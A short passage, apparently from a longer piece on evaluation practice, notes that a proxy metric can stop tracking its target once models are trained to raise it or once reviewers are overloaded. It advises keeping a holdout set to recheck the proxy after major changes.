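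The relationship can also stop holding once a team trains models to raise the proxy, or when reviewers become overloaded. A company that relies on a proxy should keep a small holdout running and check the proxy against it whenever the model or the way developers work changes substantially.
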